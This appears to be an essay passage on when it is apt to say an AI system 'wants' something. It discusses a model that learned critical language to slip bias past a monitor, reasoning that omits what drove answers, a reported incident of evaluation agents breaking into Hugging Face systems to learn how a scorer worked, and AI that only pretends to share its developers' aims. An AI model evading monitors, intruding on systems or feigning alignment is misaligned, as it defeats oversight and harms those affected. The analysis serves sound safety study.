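Even if we avoid words like "wants", we still have to predict what the system will do. Suppose a coding agent has failed to install a program, and an engineer blocks the website it tried to download from. If she thinks the agent wants the program installed, she will expect it to try another website and will check what else it can reach. She would expect it to stop if she thought it was following a fixed series of steps. She cannot work out what it will do from the model's billions of weights.

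Mental words also mark distinctions that a plain description of the behaviour leaves out. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have done this *in order to* mislead the monitor. Or training may have given it a reflex to write harshly about those applicants, as an opossum plays dead without considering what the predator will believe.

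The two explanations predict different behaviour if the model learns that the monitor now also looks for critical language. A model that intends to mislead the monitor should find another way to convey the bias, while a model acting on reflex should behave as before. Smith and colleagues expect a reflex in this case because the training was so narrow, but say we would have to investigate to find out.

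We can combine McDermott's advice with the engineer's need for predictions by temporarily replacing "wants" with a meaningless label, as in "the agent is G0034 towards passing the tests". If we can still predict what the agent will do when someone blocks its first method, the evidence supports the description. If we can say only that it has passed tests before, "wants" implied more than we knew.

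### A statement of motive

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that the attack seemed primarily motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than by stealing the answer keys.

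The investigation drew on what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. Written reasoning is useful evidence of a motive, but it can be incomplete. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which hints often changed a model's answers, although the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 20–30% of those cases. Messages between agents have the advantage that other agents acted on them, so an investigator can compare what a message proposed with what its readers then did. Even so, a motive that fits most agents in a large group may not be the motive of every agent.

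The statement is useful because it could turn out to be wrong. If similar agents mainly want to understand the scorer, giving them a full description of it should remove most of their reason to break in, while giving them the answers should not. If they want the answers, the reverse should be true. If they want a high score, either might be enough, because either would help them get one. Developers could test this in a sealed copy of the evaluation.

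We can't tell from the statement whether the agents would resist a change to their goals or look for a scorer in a task that had none, and we certainly can't conclude that they felt curious.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

How well a statement about what a system wants applies to new situations depends partly on how the system is organised. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, Carlsmith distinguishes *clean* systems from *messy* ones. A clean system keeps its goal in one place, separate from general reasoning and planning abilities that can serve any goal, so if training changed the goal, the same abilities would immediately serve the new one. In a messy system, what looks like pursuit of a goal comes from a mix of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and there may be no clear line between what the system wants, what it believes and what it is good at.

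Carlsmith regards the difference between explicit planning and following rules of thumb as a matter of degree, and says that the distinction isn't fully clear to him. He expects explicit planning to be favoured when a system must work flexibly in many environments, because rules of thumb fail when circumstances change, and rules of thumb to be favoured when it must work fast in a narrow range of environments. For example, a bond trader with the right instincts may outperform one who reasons about every trade, but do badly trading cryptocurrency.

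If a system's goals and abilities are mixed, it may also be worse at work that it does only as a means to something else. Carlsmith imagines two men applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so that he can donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will slow him down however hard he tries. Similarly, a messy AI system that only pretended to share its developers' aims might do its tasks less well than one that really shared them, whereas a clean system could do them equally well whether or not it was pretending.

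Evidence that a clean system pursues an outcome in one setting is a good guide to what it will pursue in others, because the same goal directs all its planning. We have to test a messy system in each new setting. Carlsmith places people between the two. For example, someone who takes a biscuit as she passes the jar wants a biscuit, but we wouldn't expect her to drive to the shop for one.
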